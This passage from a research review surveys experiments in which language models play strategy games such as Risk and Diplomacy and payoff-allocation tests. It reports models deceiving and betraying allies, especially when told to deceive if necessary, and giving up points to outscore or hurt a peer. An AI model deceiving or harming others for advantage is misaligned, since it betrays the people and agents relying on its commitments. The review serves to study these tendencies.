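In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied temporary alliances in a four-player conquest game based on *Risk*. Each player had a secret objective, and only one player could win. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2. A mixed group of models kept about 70% of their agreements. Models that could not negotiate won 12% of their games, compared with 22% for those that could.

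Changing the instructions had large effects in both board games. When O'Neill and colleagues told models to deceive if necessary, the share of negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21% to 83%, and the models' win rate rose from 22% to 33%. In Diplomacy, prompting players to treat their units as conquistadors reduced one small model's share of orders to stay put from 59% to 24%. Another model won nine games out of ten with that prompt and three out of ten without it.

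### A lead or a larger payoff

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models would accept a smaller payoff to finish ahead of a peer. Eight models chose how to allocate points between themselves and another model. In one version, the options included 5 points for the chooser and 7 for its peer, or 4 for the chooser and 2 for its peer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 consistently chose the second option, giving up a point to turn a deficit of 2 into a lead of 2.

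Under Grieco's formula, the first option is worth 5 − 2k and the second 4 + 2k, so this choice implies that k is above 0.25. In another version, the same two models declined to give up 2 more points for a lead 1 point larger, which implies that k is below 2. If the formula describes them at all, they gave some weight to the gap but would give up only a limited number of points to widen it.

Other models behaved differently. Grok 3 Mini mostly maximised its own points, while Llama 4 Maverick sometimes accepted losses to hurt its peer. In one exchange, a Qwen model gave up 4 points to reduce its opponent's score. Mistral Small also chose the 4–2 option but called it fair, so motives were hard to identify.

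The result is weak evidence of relative-gains pressure. The peer could not use its points to attack, so a model that cared only about safety should have taken the 5. The prompt described a competitive evaluation, which may have led the models to try to outscore the peer. The experiment suggests that some models will pursue a lead even when it does not make them safer, at least if the situation looks like a contest.

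### What role-play can show

Games can show that models are able to reason in the ways both incentives require. In Chupilkin's experiment, GPT-5 reasoned that attacking first would avoid its worst outcome, and other agents refused to attack so that cooperation would continue. Comparing versions of one game also shows how a single change, such as adding a third player, affects behaviour.

A game cannot show which goals an autonomous system would have, because the game's designers supply the goals and often rank the outcomes. A model that betrays an ally in *Risk* may simply be playing well under rules that allow betrayal. It also loses nothing if it loses the game, whereas an autonomous system in the real world could lose its computers and any chance of achieving its goals. The reasoning that models write down is limited evidence of their motives, and Chupilkin warns against treating it as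 direct access to a stable mental state.

Models' good behaviour in ordinary conversation may be just as misleading. O'Neill and colleagues argue that their game led models to deceive and betray in ways they would have refused to if asked directly. An autonomous system in a real contest might behave more as models did in the game than as they do in conversation.

No published experiment appears to test whether AI systems attack a weak third party because they fear a rival. The agents in Chupilkin's three-player game are equals. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) comes closer by giving some agents power over others, as bosses over workers or kings over peasants, but it examines how they share resources, not whether two strong rivals would race to seize what a weak party owns. A direct test could give two equally strong models a weak neighbour whose resources either could take, then vary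 how much strength the conquest uses up and whether the other model can attack during it.
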